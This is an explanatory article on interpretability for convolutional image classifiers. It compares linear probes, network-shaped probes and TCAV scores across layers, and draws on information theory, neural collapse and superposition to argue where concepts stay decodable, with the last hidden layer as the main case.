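# Choosing which layer of a convolutional network to inspect for a concept

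## Layers, concepts and the classifiers that look for them

A convolutional network is a neural network that sorts images into classes by passing them through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and the last step turns the final numbers into a score for every class. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers in between represent, so a researcher who wants to know what a finished network detects in a photograph has to examine them. One common way is to choose a concept, meaning a property that people can name, and train a small second classifier to recognise it from the numbers at one layer.

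The difficulty is choosing which layer to inspect. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021), a paper on explaining networks through concepts, uses the example of a network that predicts people's job titles from their photographs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this network has learned "stethoscope", which would be a sensible cue for "physician". The network may have dozens of layers, and the researcher could attach the second classifier to any of them. Some researchers inspect only the last layer before the class scores. Others start there and work back toward the input until they find the concept, or test every layer and compare the results. These procedures can give different answers for the same network because of how the image is transformed as it passes through the layers.

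### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, usually replaces a negative result with zero, and writes the outcome into a new grid called a feature map. A high value means that spot in the image matches the filter's pattern, so the map records where the pattern appears and how strongly. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) illustrates this with arrows from the strongest responses in a map to the matching places in the photograph. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 maps, also called channels, and the numbers in them are the layer's activations for that image.

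Pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each small window with one number, such as its maximum or average. Filters that move two positions at a time also shrink them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the map sizes for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from a widely used family. The maps start at 24 by 24 positions in 64 channels, then go to 12 by 12 in 128 channels, 6 by 6 in 256, and 3 by 3 in 512. Each step quarters the number of positions but only doubles the number of channels, so the number of activations halves each time, from 36,864 to 18,432, 9,216 and then 4,608.

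Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its average, leaving 512 numbers, which a linear layer turns into class scores. The layer that feeds this final linear layer is called the last hidden layer, or the penultimate layer. *Network In Network* (2013), which introduced global average pooling, says that it "sums out the spatial information". This is mostly an advantage for sorting people by job, since a stethoscope is a clue to the wearer's profession wherever it appears in the frame. But averaging loses the difference between a stethoscope around a neck and one lying on a table unless an earlier filter has given that arrangement its own channel. Older designs instead feed the last feature maps into fully connected layers, which can keep some of the layout because they have a separate weight for every position.

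### Turning a concept into a test

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept with a positive set of images that show it and a negative set, often random photographs, that do not. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of the network's classes. Some of the paper's experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a concept classifier to distinguish them. The network's weights stay frozen, so the classifier can use only information that was already in the activations.

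The negative images matter as much as the positive ones. A classifier that merely detects "something medical" will pass for a stethoscope detector if the negatives are random pictures of streets, dogs and furniture, but not if they show syringes and blood-pressure cuffs. In some of their tests, Kim and colleagues deliberately choose similar negatives, using dotted and meshed textures for "striped". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review research into the inner workings of networks in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They list the need for such carefully chosen data as one of the method's two main challenges, and add that the method can only find concepts somebody already thought to look for.

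A classifier's accuracy on its own training images is very weak evidence that a layer encodes the concept. With 30 positive and 30 negative images at a layer with 4,608 activations, a flat boundary can almost always separate the 60 points perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training, and compare it with chance. Chance is 50% when the two sets are the same size, but with nine negatives for every positive, a classifier that always answers "no" scores 90%. Small held-out sets also make the results noisy. With 20 images, guessing by coin toss gets at least 14 right about 6% of the time.

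A concept is decodable from a layer when a stated kind of concept classifier beats chance on held-out images by a clear margin. But a classifier can pass this test by detecting something that often appears with the concept. If most of the people wearing stethoscopes in both the training and held-out images also wear white coats, a classifier that detects coats will do well on both. Sharkey and colleagues consider such spurious correlations a considerable risk in layers with many activations, and recommend further tests on images from a different source.

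### Linear and network-shaped classifiers

The simplest concept classifier is a linear probe. It takes a layer's activations as a list z, with any feature maps flattened into one long list, and computes the score w·z + b, where w contains a weight for each activation and b is a constant. It then compares the score with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, liken such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They also point out that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

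The weights w also have a geometric meaning. They form an arrow at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, pointing from the images without the concept to the images with it. Kim and colleagues call this arrow the concept activation vector, or CAV. From it they compute the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when their activations move slightly along the arrow. They warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, so having one in hand proves nothing about the concept. (Usage varies: Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey, treat CAVs and probing as separate approaches, mainly because probing in language research tends to use classifiers with more than two labels.)

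Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili use a more powerful classifier. They split the network at the inspected layer and write it as g(f(x)), where f is everything up to that layer and g is everything after it. Their network-shaped concept classifier is a copy of g with the output changed to a yes or no. It starts from g's weights, and they retrain it on the concept images while keeping f fixed. They reason that the rest of the network can extract from these activations only what g's architecture allows, so the classifier should have the same limit. Starting from trained weights also reduces the number of concept images it needs.

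Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, arrived at much the same rule for language models, that a probe should resemble the component whose abilities are being tested. They note that the linear probe is a special case of this rule. Only a linear map remains after the last hidden layer, so a classifier shaped like the rest of the network is a linear probe there. At earlier layers, such a classifier copies the structure of more layers, which makes it more powerful but means it takes more resources to train, while a linear probe stays linear at every layer.

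Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili show the gap in a small constructed case. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on photographs of dogs and cats captioned with the matching word, so the caption "cat" never appeared on a dog. They then examined the third layer for the caption "cat" and scored its logical relations to the class "dog", where 0.5 means no relation. The network-shaped classifier gave scores of 0.78 and 0.89 to the two relations they had built in. A linear classifier gave about the same score to all four relations they tested, so the built-in pattern disappeared. The experiment covers one artificial concept in one network, and its scores measure relations to a class rather than decoding accuracy. The result still fits the idea that an earlier layer can hold a concept in a form that the rest of the network can extract but a weighted sum cannot.

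### Information and usable information

"Hold" needs a more exact meaning here, and information theory has one that involves no classifier at all. Let C be the concept, 1 if an image has it and 0 if not, and let Z be the activations at some layer. The entropy H(C) measures the uncertainty about C before anyone looks at the activations. It is one bit if half of the images have the concept. H(C|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

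I(C;Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

Now compare an earlier layer Z₁ with a later layer Z₂. The network computes Z₂ from Z₁ and from nothing else, and under that condition the data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(C;Z₂) ≤ I(C;Z₁)

Further computation on the activations cannot add information about the stethoscope. (Residual networks such as ResNet-18 also route activations around some of their layers, so for them this limit applies between the ends of whole blocks.) By this measure, the raw image is always the best place to look for any concept, which doesn't help someone choose a layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

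Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does depend on who is looking. Fix a family V of permitted classifiers, for instance all linear probes. Each member outputs a probability for C, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write Hᵥ(C|Z) for the lowest loss any member of V can approach with the activations, and Hᵥ(C|∅) for the lowest without them. The V-information, or usable information, is the improvement:

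Iᵥ(Z→C) = Hᵥ(C|∅) − Hᵥ(C|Z)

Xu and colleagues require the family V to include the option of ignoring the activations, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the result equals the mutual information. For a restricted family, it can be much smaller, and it does not obey the data-processing inequality. In their example of an encrypted message, someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the message as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing until a program decrypts it. Decryption adds a great deal of usable information, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

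The same thing happens in a network with two binary inputs. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, independently and equally often, and let the concept be their exclusive-or, present when exactly one of them is 1. The inputs determine the concept completely, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe computes a score s(a,b) = w₁a + w₂b + t, and whatever the weights,

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

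A perfect probe would need both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. The probe with the lowest loss sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half. Its usable information is exactly zero. (A hand-picked threshold can classify three of the four cases correctly, but never all four.)

The next layer has two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a + b − 1, with negative values replaced by zero. The combination h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe on this layer classifies every input correctly. Two more layers follow, chosen here to suit a different task.

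| Layer | Activations for inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Mutual information with the concept | Usable by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: a, b | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| First layer: h₁, h₂ | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (2,1) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second layer: the count, h₁ alone | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Third layer: "at least one" | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

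The first layer adds no information, and it loses the difference between (0,1) and (1,0), which doesn't matter for this concept. If the network's task is only to detect whether at least one input is 1, it can drop h₂ and keep the count. The concept then corresponds to the middle value on a line, and no single threshold separates the middle from both ends. A linear probe again recovers no information about the concept, although a classifier with one hidden layer could still recover it perfectly. The third layer gives (1,1) and (0,1) the same value, so no classifier can distinguish them. Linearly usable information nonetheless rises from 0 to 0.31 bits at this step while total information falls, so a better linear probe result doesn't show that a layer holds more information about the concept.

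Alain and Bengio measured the rising part of this pattern by placing linear probes throughout ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18. The probes predicted the classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the network had been trained. Their error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, with one tiny reversal in between. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the researchers averaged each channel over all positions to save memory. The number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048, so the later probes had more features to use. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, they found that layers with random weights cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from re-expressing the image in a nonlinear way.

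Those probes were trained to detect the same classes the network was built to predict, and training puts direct pressure on the last hidden layer to make these classes linearly separable. Training a network to predict job titles puts no such direct pressure on it to make stethoscopes linearly separable. Linear decodability of the stethoscope may well rise through the earlier layers and then fall, even though the information about it can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Pimentel and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models, using a probe built like one of the model's own components. The usable information about a sentence's grammatical structure was highest in the middle layers, with a peak of 28.0 bits at layer 7 of BERT, compared with an estimated total of 31.2 bits that they take to be the same at every layer.

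## How a concept can stop being decodable before the last hidden layer

A concept classifier may succeed at one layer and fail at a later one because the network has put the concept into a form that a linear probe cannot use, or because it has destroyed information about the concept. Both reasons appear in the small exclusive-or network. In an image network, pooling and rectifiers can destroy information, and training largely determines which information is lost.

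### Pooling and rectifiers

Suppose a filter detects short strokes, and one row of its feature map reads 4, 0, 4, 0 for one image and 0, 4, 4, 0 for another. The strokes have a gap between them in the first image and touch in the second. Max pooling over windows of two turns both rows into 4, 4, so this channel no longer distinguishes touching strokes from separate ones. Average pooling turns both rows into 2, 2. It also produces 2, 2 from a row of 2, 2, 2, 2, which might come from a faint, even texture with no distinct strokes.

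The concept can still be decodable from another channel. If a filter before the pooling responded only to double-width strokes, it would give the two images different values. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) identifies max pooling and filters that skip positions as the parts of a standard network that have no inverse. It adds that designers include them to make the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image, so some loss of position information is intentional.

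A rectifier, the step that replaces negative results with zero, can also give different inputs the same output. If a unit computes −3 for an image of a physician without a stethoscope and −1 for an image of a physician with one, both values become 0. The difference survives if a second unit computes 3 and 1 for the same two images. A rectifier therefore erases a concept only when no unit in the layer still separates the images.

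Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 units each on four datasets of small images. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of a given class, depending on the dataset, compared with 14% to 21% before training. At least half of the units in the layer output zero for every image of some classes but were active for others. A unit that outputs zero for every physician can still help separate physicians from chefs, but it can't help tell one physician from another. The networks had no convolutional layers, and the researchers tested no activation function other than the rectifier, so the percentages may not hold for a ResNet.

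### What the task does not need

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili expect a network that predicts job titles to discard the colour of people's shoes after the first few layers. Part of the reason lies in the training loss. Take a network with only two classes, and let m be the margin by which the correct job's score exceeds the other. Suppose shoe colour raises this margin by c for half of the people and lowers it by c for the other half, whatever their job. The standard loss for an image is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so the average over both halves is

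L(c) = ½ log(1 + e^−(m+c)) + ½ log(1 + e^−(m−c))

Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss is lowest at c = 0, where shoe colour has no effect. With m = 2, it is 0.127 at c = 0 and 0.181 at c = 1. Training therefore pushes shoe colour out of the class scores.

Shoe colour can stay in the activations even if the task doesn't need it, because the final linear layer can give it a weight of zero. However, many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weights in earlier layers that pass shoe colour along increase this penalty without reducing the loss, so training tends to shrink them. Finding out how far this goes in practice requires experiments that track unneeded concepts through trained networks.

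### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented an extreme form of this compression in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They call this late period the terminal phase of training.

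At intervals they recorded the activations h of the last hidden layer for the training images and computed the mean μₖ of each class k. Two quantities summarise the spread. The within-class covariance averages (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over all images, and measures how far images lie from the mean of their own class. The between-class covariance does the same for the distances of the class means from the overall mean. Papyan and colleagues observed four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

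- The within-class covariance shrinks toward zero, so images of one class gather around their mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and equal angles from one another. With K classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(K−1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

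If the first change were complete, the last hidden layer would give every physician the same activations, and no classifier could use them to tell which physicians wore a stethoscope. A concept classifier might still score well by detecting the job and labeling every physician "stethoscope", provided that most physicians wear one and few other people do. Concepts that depend only on the class would remain fully decodable, because a flat boundary can separate any group of such equally spaced means from the rest. For instance, a linear probe could still find "works in a hospital" if each job in the network's list either always or never involves a hospital.

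Many networks stop well short of this. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in Papyan and colleagues' measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation is around 0.0001 on handwritten digits but above 1 on their subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a similar ratio in a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. Perfect training accuracy doesn't guarantee collapse either. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small network classified all its training digits correctly from the tenth pass through the data, but the ratio only fell from about 0.3 to 0.1 in the first phase of training, which used the standard loss alone. It dropped below 0.01 after 310 passes, during a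 second phase.

Papyan and colleagues also measured collapse on training images, whereas a concept classifier is usually applied to images outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, can collapse on its training images but not on test images. Measurements on training images may therefore overstate how much a researcher would lose by inspecting the last hidden layer.

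Even a layer that appears to have collapsed can retain differences within a class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, combined the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five combined labels until convergence. They then recovered the original ten classes by clustering the network's activations, without using the ten labels. The small variation left within each pair still distinguished its two classes, even though the training labels didn't require it. This is good evidence against assuming that collapse erases such differences. It is weaker evidence that a stethoscope would stay decodable, because a stethoscope changes only a small part of the picture, while two classes of object differ in many visible ways.

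### How far the compression reaches

The same compression appears in a weaker form before the last hidden layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that in earlier measurements, the within-to-between ratio fell progressively across the layers of trained networks. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found this pattern in their six-layer networks, where the ratio also kept falling at every layer as training continued. On CIFAR-10, the ratio at the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end.

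Results for the earliest layers conflict, however. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, tracked a simpler version of the ratio in fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets. It tended to rise during training in the earlier layers, and only the later layers compressed their classes. The different measure or architectures may explain the disagreement with Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto. Sciandra and colleagues also replaced the compressing layers with a small classifier partway through training, and the shortened networks were about as accurate as the full ones. For a concept that varies within classes, the layers just before the compression starts seem safer to inspect than those after it.

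Where that point lies differs between networks. According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), earlier experiments on image classification found that the degree of collapse in intermediate layers depends heavily on the number of classes, the image resolution and whether training used altered copies of the images. Depth also matters, at least in theory. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the lowest-loss solutions for deep residual networks with a penalty on their weights are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as the network gets deeper. Ordinary training may not reach these solutions.

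### Merged concepts

Collapse pulls together images from one class, but a network can also stop separating concepts that have similar implications for its task, whichever classes they appear in. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili suggest that the last layer of the job-title network might still reveal that an image contains a medical instrument, but no longer that the instrument is a stethoscope. Stethoscopes, syringes and blood-pressure cuffs all suggest medical jobs, so telling them apart may do little to help the network predict the job title.

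A short calculation shows how well random negatives can hide such a merger. Suppose a layer keeps a single fact about instruments, whether the image shows a medical one, and a concept classifier for "stethoscope" has to work with that. Its best strategy is to answer "stethoscope" whenever there is a medical instrument. On a balanced set it gets every positive image right and fails on the negatives that show some other instrument. If these make up a share q of the negatives, its accuracy is

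½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

| Negative images | Share showing another medical instrument | Accuracy for "stethoscope" |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 5% | 97.5% |
| Photographs from hospitals and clinics | 40% | 80% |
| Other medical instruments only | 100% | 50% |

The layer is the same in all three rows, but the researcher would report that it encodes stethoscopes almost perfectly if the negatives were random, and not at all if they were other instruments. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem if they come from the same mixture. A direct check is to count how often the classifier trained on random negatives labels syringes and blood-pressure cuffs as stethoscopes. In this example, it would mislabel all of them. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili define a concept by contrasting its examples with a random set, so their definition could hide the merger they describe.

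They also report what may be a real case, in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places sorted into 365 classes. They took ready-made concept classifiers from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an earlier method for explaining networks, and ranked photographs of places by each classifier's output. The classifiers for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse race track, and some photographs ranked at the top for more than one animal. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili infer that the layer has merged the individual animals into a single "animal" concept, apparently because the kind of animal does not matter for recognising places.

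Another explanation for the same photographs is that the classifiers had learned the background, much as a stethoscope classifier can learn white coats. Pictures of sheep, cows and elephants often show open ground too, and a network trained to recognise places is likely to represent dirt fields. If the layer held a merged "animal" concept, the highest-ranked photographs should be full of animals. In their caption to the examples, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili lean toward the background explanation, warning that concepts can capture irrelevant information when nobody checks their quality.

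The background explanation looks more likely, but the evidence is only five top-ranked photographs for each animal, and a photograph of a race track may well include horses. Photographs of animals indoors and of empty dirt fields would help to decide, because a classifier for "animal" should respond to the first set and a classifier for the background to the second. Even a clear result for "animal" would not show that the network had lost the concept "sheep" before the last hidden layer. Showing that would require decoding "sheep" from an earlier layer of the same network, and the ranking covers only the last hidden layer.

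### Changes of form without loss

Some concepts only seem to vanish because the researcher is looking for them in the wrong form. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined single units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. In one of its middle-to-late layers, they found a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit dedicated to cars, and its weights spread the car signal over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

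Someone who inspected that next layer one unit at a time would find dog detectors with an odd response to cars, and might conclude that the network had dropped "car". A linear probe combines units and so can do better. Let d be the strength of the dog signal and c the strength of the car signal, and suppose two units compute

u₁ = 3d + c and u₂ = 2d + c

Units u₁ and u₂ both respond more strongly to dogs than to cars, yet 3u₂ − 2u₁ exactly equals the car signal, c. Recovery is perfect because there are as many units as signals. With more signals than units, a weighted sum picks up some interference, but this does little harm if the signals rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. Olah and colleagues based their account on the network's weights and images, so it is still an inference that a probe would recover the car signal in InceptionV1.

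Gorton (2024) found further evidence of hidden features in the same network, InceptionV1, by applying sparse autoencoders to its early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a longer list. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that were not visible when units were examined separately. Unlike a concept classifier, this method needs no labelled examples, but somebody still has to work out what each feature represents.

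### Classification without discarding information

If good classification required a network to throw information away, a researcher could expect most unneeded concepts to be gone by the later layers. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this assumption by building i-RevNet, a convolutional network whose layers all have an exact inverse until the final stage. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y. Leaving aside a reshuffling step, it outputs

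x′ = y and y′ = x + F(y)

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and rectifiers. F itself may lose information, but the block as a whole does not. The value of y is still there as x′, so anyone can compute F(y) again and subtract it from y′ to get x back. With x = 5, y = 2 and F(2) = 1, the output is (2, 6), and 6 − 1 returns the 5. In place of pooling, i-RevNet shrinks its feature maps by moving neighbouring positions into separate channels, which preserves every number.

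Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of i-RevNet on ImageNet and compared them with a standard ResNet-50, which misclassified 24.7% of the validation images. The larger i-RevNet had the same error rate but used 181 million parameters, compared with the ResNet's 26 million. The smaller one had 29 million parameters and misclassified 26.7%. The researchers could reconstruct validation images from the smaller version's final convolutional activations with a relative error of about three parts in a million. The network averages each feature map, applies a rectifier and computes the class scores only after that point.

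These results show that a network can classify well without discarding information in its convolutional layers. Ordinary networks may still discard it, because they contain the pooling and skipped positions that i-RevNet was built to avoid. An exact inverse also does not make every concept easy to decode. Linear classifiers for ImageNet classes were less accurate on earlier blocks of i-RevNet than on later ones, as they were in the ResNet, so successive blocks rearranged the activations to suit the task.

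This rearrangement leaves most other differences between images small in the final convolutional activations. The smaller i-RevNet represents an image with about 150,000 numbers, so the image can change slightly in that many independent directions. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of these directions account for 80% of the total effect on those activations (measured by squared size), and 10,000 account for 97%. If a stethoscope changed the image mainly along the remaining directions, the network's exact inverse would still recover it, but a linear probe trained on 30 images of each kind could easily miss it.

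## The case for inspecting only the last hidden layer

The final linear layer computes the score of each class from the activations of the last hidden layer and from nothing else. If a is the list of activations, and a class has weights w and a constant b, its score is

y = w·a + b

Two images with identical activations at this layer therefore get identical scores, however much they differed earlier in the network. If the last hidden layer no longer registers a stethoscope, the stethoscope cannot affect the choice between "physician" and "chef" from that point on. A researcher who wants to know what the decision rests on has good reason to look here first, and the layer is also the smallest and cheapest to examine. (Researchers who try to correct a network by retraining only its final linear layer depend on the contents of the same layer.)

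The argument covers only what happens after the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the stethoscope may have raised an activation for "medical setting", which then affects the score.

### One linear step from the decision

Let v be a concept activation vector for the last hidden layer, and let w be a class's weight vector. Adding ε·v to the layer's activations changes the class score by exactly ε(w·v), for every image and for steps of any size. A step at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers, so a derivative predicts only the effect of very small steps. The last hidden layer also allows exact comparisons between classes. The same step changes the gap between the "physician" and "nurse" scores by ε(w₁ − w₂)·v, where w₁ and w₂ are the two classes' weights, and this can be negative even if the physician score rises. Kim and colleagues say more loosely that TCAV scores from layers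 near the output show a more direct influence on the prediction.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove several results that hold only because of this linearity. They study methods that extract concepts from a layer automatically, without labelled examples. Such methods approximate the activations by a sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction of one concept and each u is the amount of it in a given image. At the last hidden layer, the class score then splits into separate parts:

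y ≈ u₁(w·v₁) + u₂(w·v₂) + … + b

Removing the first concept lowers the score by u₁(w·v₁), whichever other concepts the image contains. Several common measures of importance, such as the drop in the score when a concept is switched off, all equal this amount at the last hidden layer, although they can disagree at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues prove that four such measures are optimal at this layer on three tests of faithfulness. Two tests measure how quickly the score changes as concepts are removed or added in order of importance. The third checks whether the importance values predict the drop in the score when a random group of concepts is removed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the theorems and also gives empirical reasons for preferring the last hidden layer.

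These theorems apply only to concepts that a method has already found in the layer. The sum is also only an approximation. When Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the relative error of the reconstructed activations was between 0.54 and 0.66, depending on the method. The extracted concepts therefore left out a good deal of what the final layer receives.

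### Activations, storage and training

A ResNet-50 processes an image in four stages, each a group of layers with feature maps of the same size. The table below gives the activation sizes for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The storage column assumes four bytes per number, and the last column counts the weights that a network-shaped concept classifier would copy and retrain.

| Where the researcher records activations | Feature maps | Activations per image | Storage for 10,000 images | Weights in a network-shaped classifier |
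|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 56 × 56, 256 channels | 802,816 | 32.1 GB | 23.3 million |
| After the second stage | 28 × 28, 512 channels | 401,408 | 16.1 GB | 22.1 million |
| After the third stage | 14 × 14, 1,024 channels | 200,704 | 8.0 GB | 15.0 million |
| After the fourth stage | 7 × 7, 2,048 channels | 100,352 | 4.0 GB | 2,049 |
| After average pooling (last hidden layer) | 1 × 1, 2,048 channels | 2,048 | 82 MB | 2,049 |

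The first stage outputs more than five times as many numbers as the photograph contains, and 392 times as many as the last hidden layer. This difference adds up because Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless concept vectors by training many, typically 500, each against a different batch of random images. With 60 new random images per batch, the activations for all 30,000 images take up about 96 GB after the first stage but only 246 MB at the last hidden layer, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

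Training a linear probe gets faster by about the same factor, since each pass over the concept images takes time proportional to the number of activations. Concept vectors usually come from a linear support vector machine. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) give the computation needed to train one as max(n, d) × min(n, d)² for n images and d activations. With 120 images, this is d × 120² at every layer in the table, so the computation also falls by the full factor of 392.

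Network-shaped classifiers also get smaller toward the output because they copy fewer layers, though nearly two thirds of the weights are in the fourth stage. After that stage, only average pooling and a linear map remain. The network-shaped classifier there is smaller than an ordinary linear probe, which would need 100,353 weights, because pooling makes all 49 positions in a channel share one weight.

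Inspecting the last hidden layer takes more computation than inspecting an earlier one, because each image has to pass through more layers. But one pass per image is enough, and the researcher can save the activations and reuse them for every concept.

### Why the TCAV score is 0 or 1 at this layer

The last hidden layer offers a further saving when the researcher wants to know how a concept affects a class. For an image x, let a(x) be the activations at the inspected layer, and let h be the function that the remaining layers apply to obtain the class score. The sensitivity of the score to a concept vector v is

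S(x) = ∇h(a(x))·v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score close to 1 means the concept pushes the prediction toward the class, a low score means it pushes the prediction strongly away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. At most layers, the gradient differs from image to image, so a program has to run every evaluation image through the network and compute the gradient from the class score back to the inspected layer.

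Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that this work is unnecessary at the last hidden layer. There h(a) = w·a + b, and the gradient of this function is w everywhere, so

S(x) = w·v for every image x

Either all images of the class have a positive sensitivity or none do. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if the dot product of the weights w and the concept vector v is above zero, and 0 otherwise, so the researcher can compute it without any evaluation images. With w = (2, −1) and v = (1, 1), the product is 1 and the score is 1. If another batch of random images had produced v = (1, 2.1), the product would be −0.1 and the score 0.

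A fraction can appear at this layer only as an average over several concept vectors. Aslam and colleagues usually train 30 vectors per concept, so an average of 0.967 means that 29 of them gave a 1.

The proof also covers a slightly earlier layer in some networks. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 the whole path from the last feature maps to the class scores is linear, apart from the constant b. The published scores are consistent with this. For the concept "necktie" in the last feature maps of an Inception-v3, SVM vectors gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which are the values that 16 ones and 14 zeros produce.

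### The last hidden layer as a stand-in for its neighbours

Aslam and colleagues also propose that the score from the last hidden layer can replace scores from the layers shortly before it. They tested this on three image networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and one language model, RoBERTa. The image datasets were CelebA (celebrity faces), ISIC (skin lesions), SCDB (artificial pictures made of geometric shapes) and ImageNet. RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. In all, the tests covered 28 concepts in 50 combinations of class and concept.

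In place of an SVM, they recommend SignalCAV, which with yes-or-no labels points from the average activations of the images without the concept to the average of those with it. To compare an earlier layer with the last hidden layer, they compute

agreement = 1 − average of |TCAV at the earlier layer − TCAV at the last hidden layer|

Guessing 0.5 for every concept would always give an agreement of at least 0.5 on this measure. Aslam and colleagues highlight values above 0.75, which correspond to an average difference of less than 0.25. The image networks exceeded 0.75 in 38 of 48 comparisons with SignalCAV and 29 of 48 with SVM vectors across the four layers before the last hidden layer. RoBERTa reached 1.000 with SignalCAV at all five layers tested.

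The ResNet-50 results show where the proposal works and where it fails. Layer4.2 is the last block before average pooling, and each row below it is one block closer to the input.

| Layer | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet | ImageNet with SVM vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
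| layer3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

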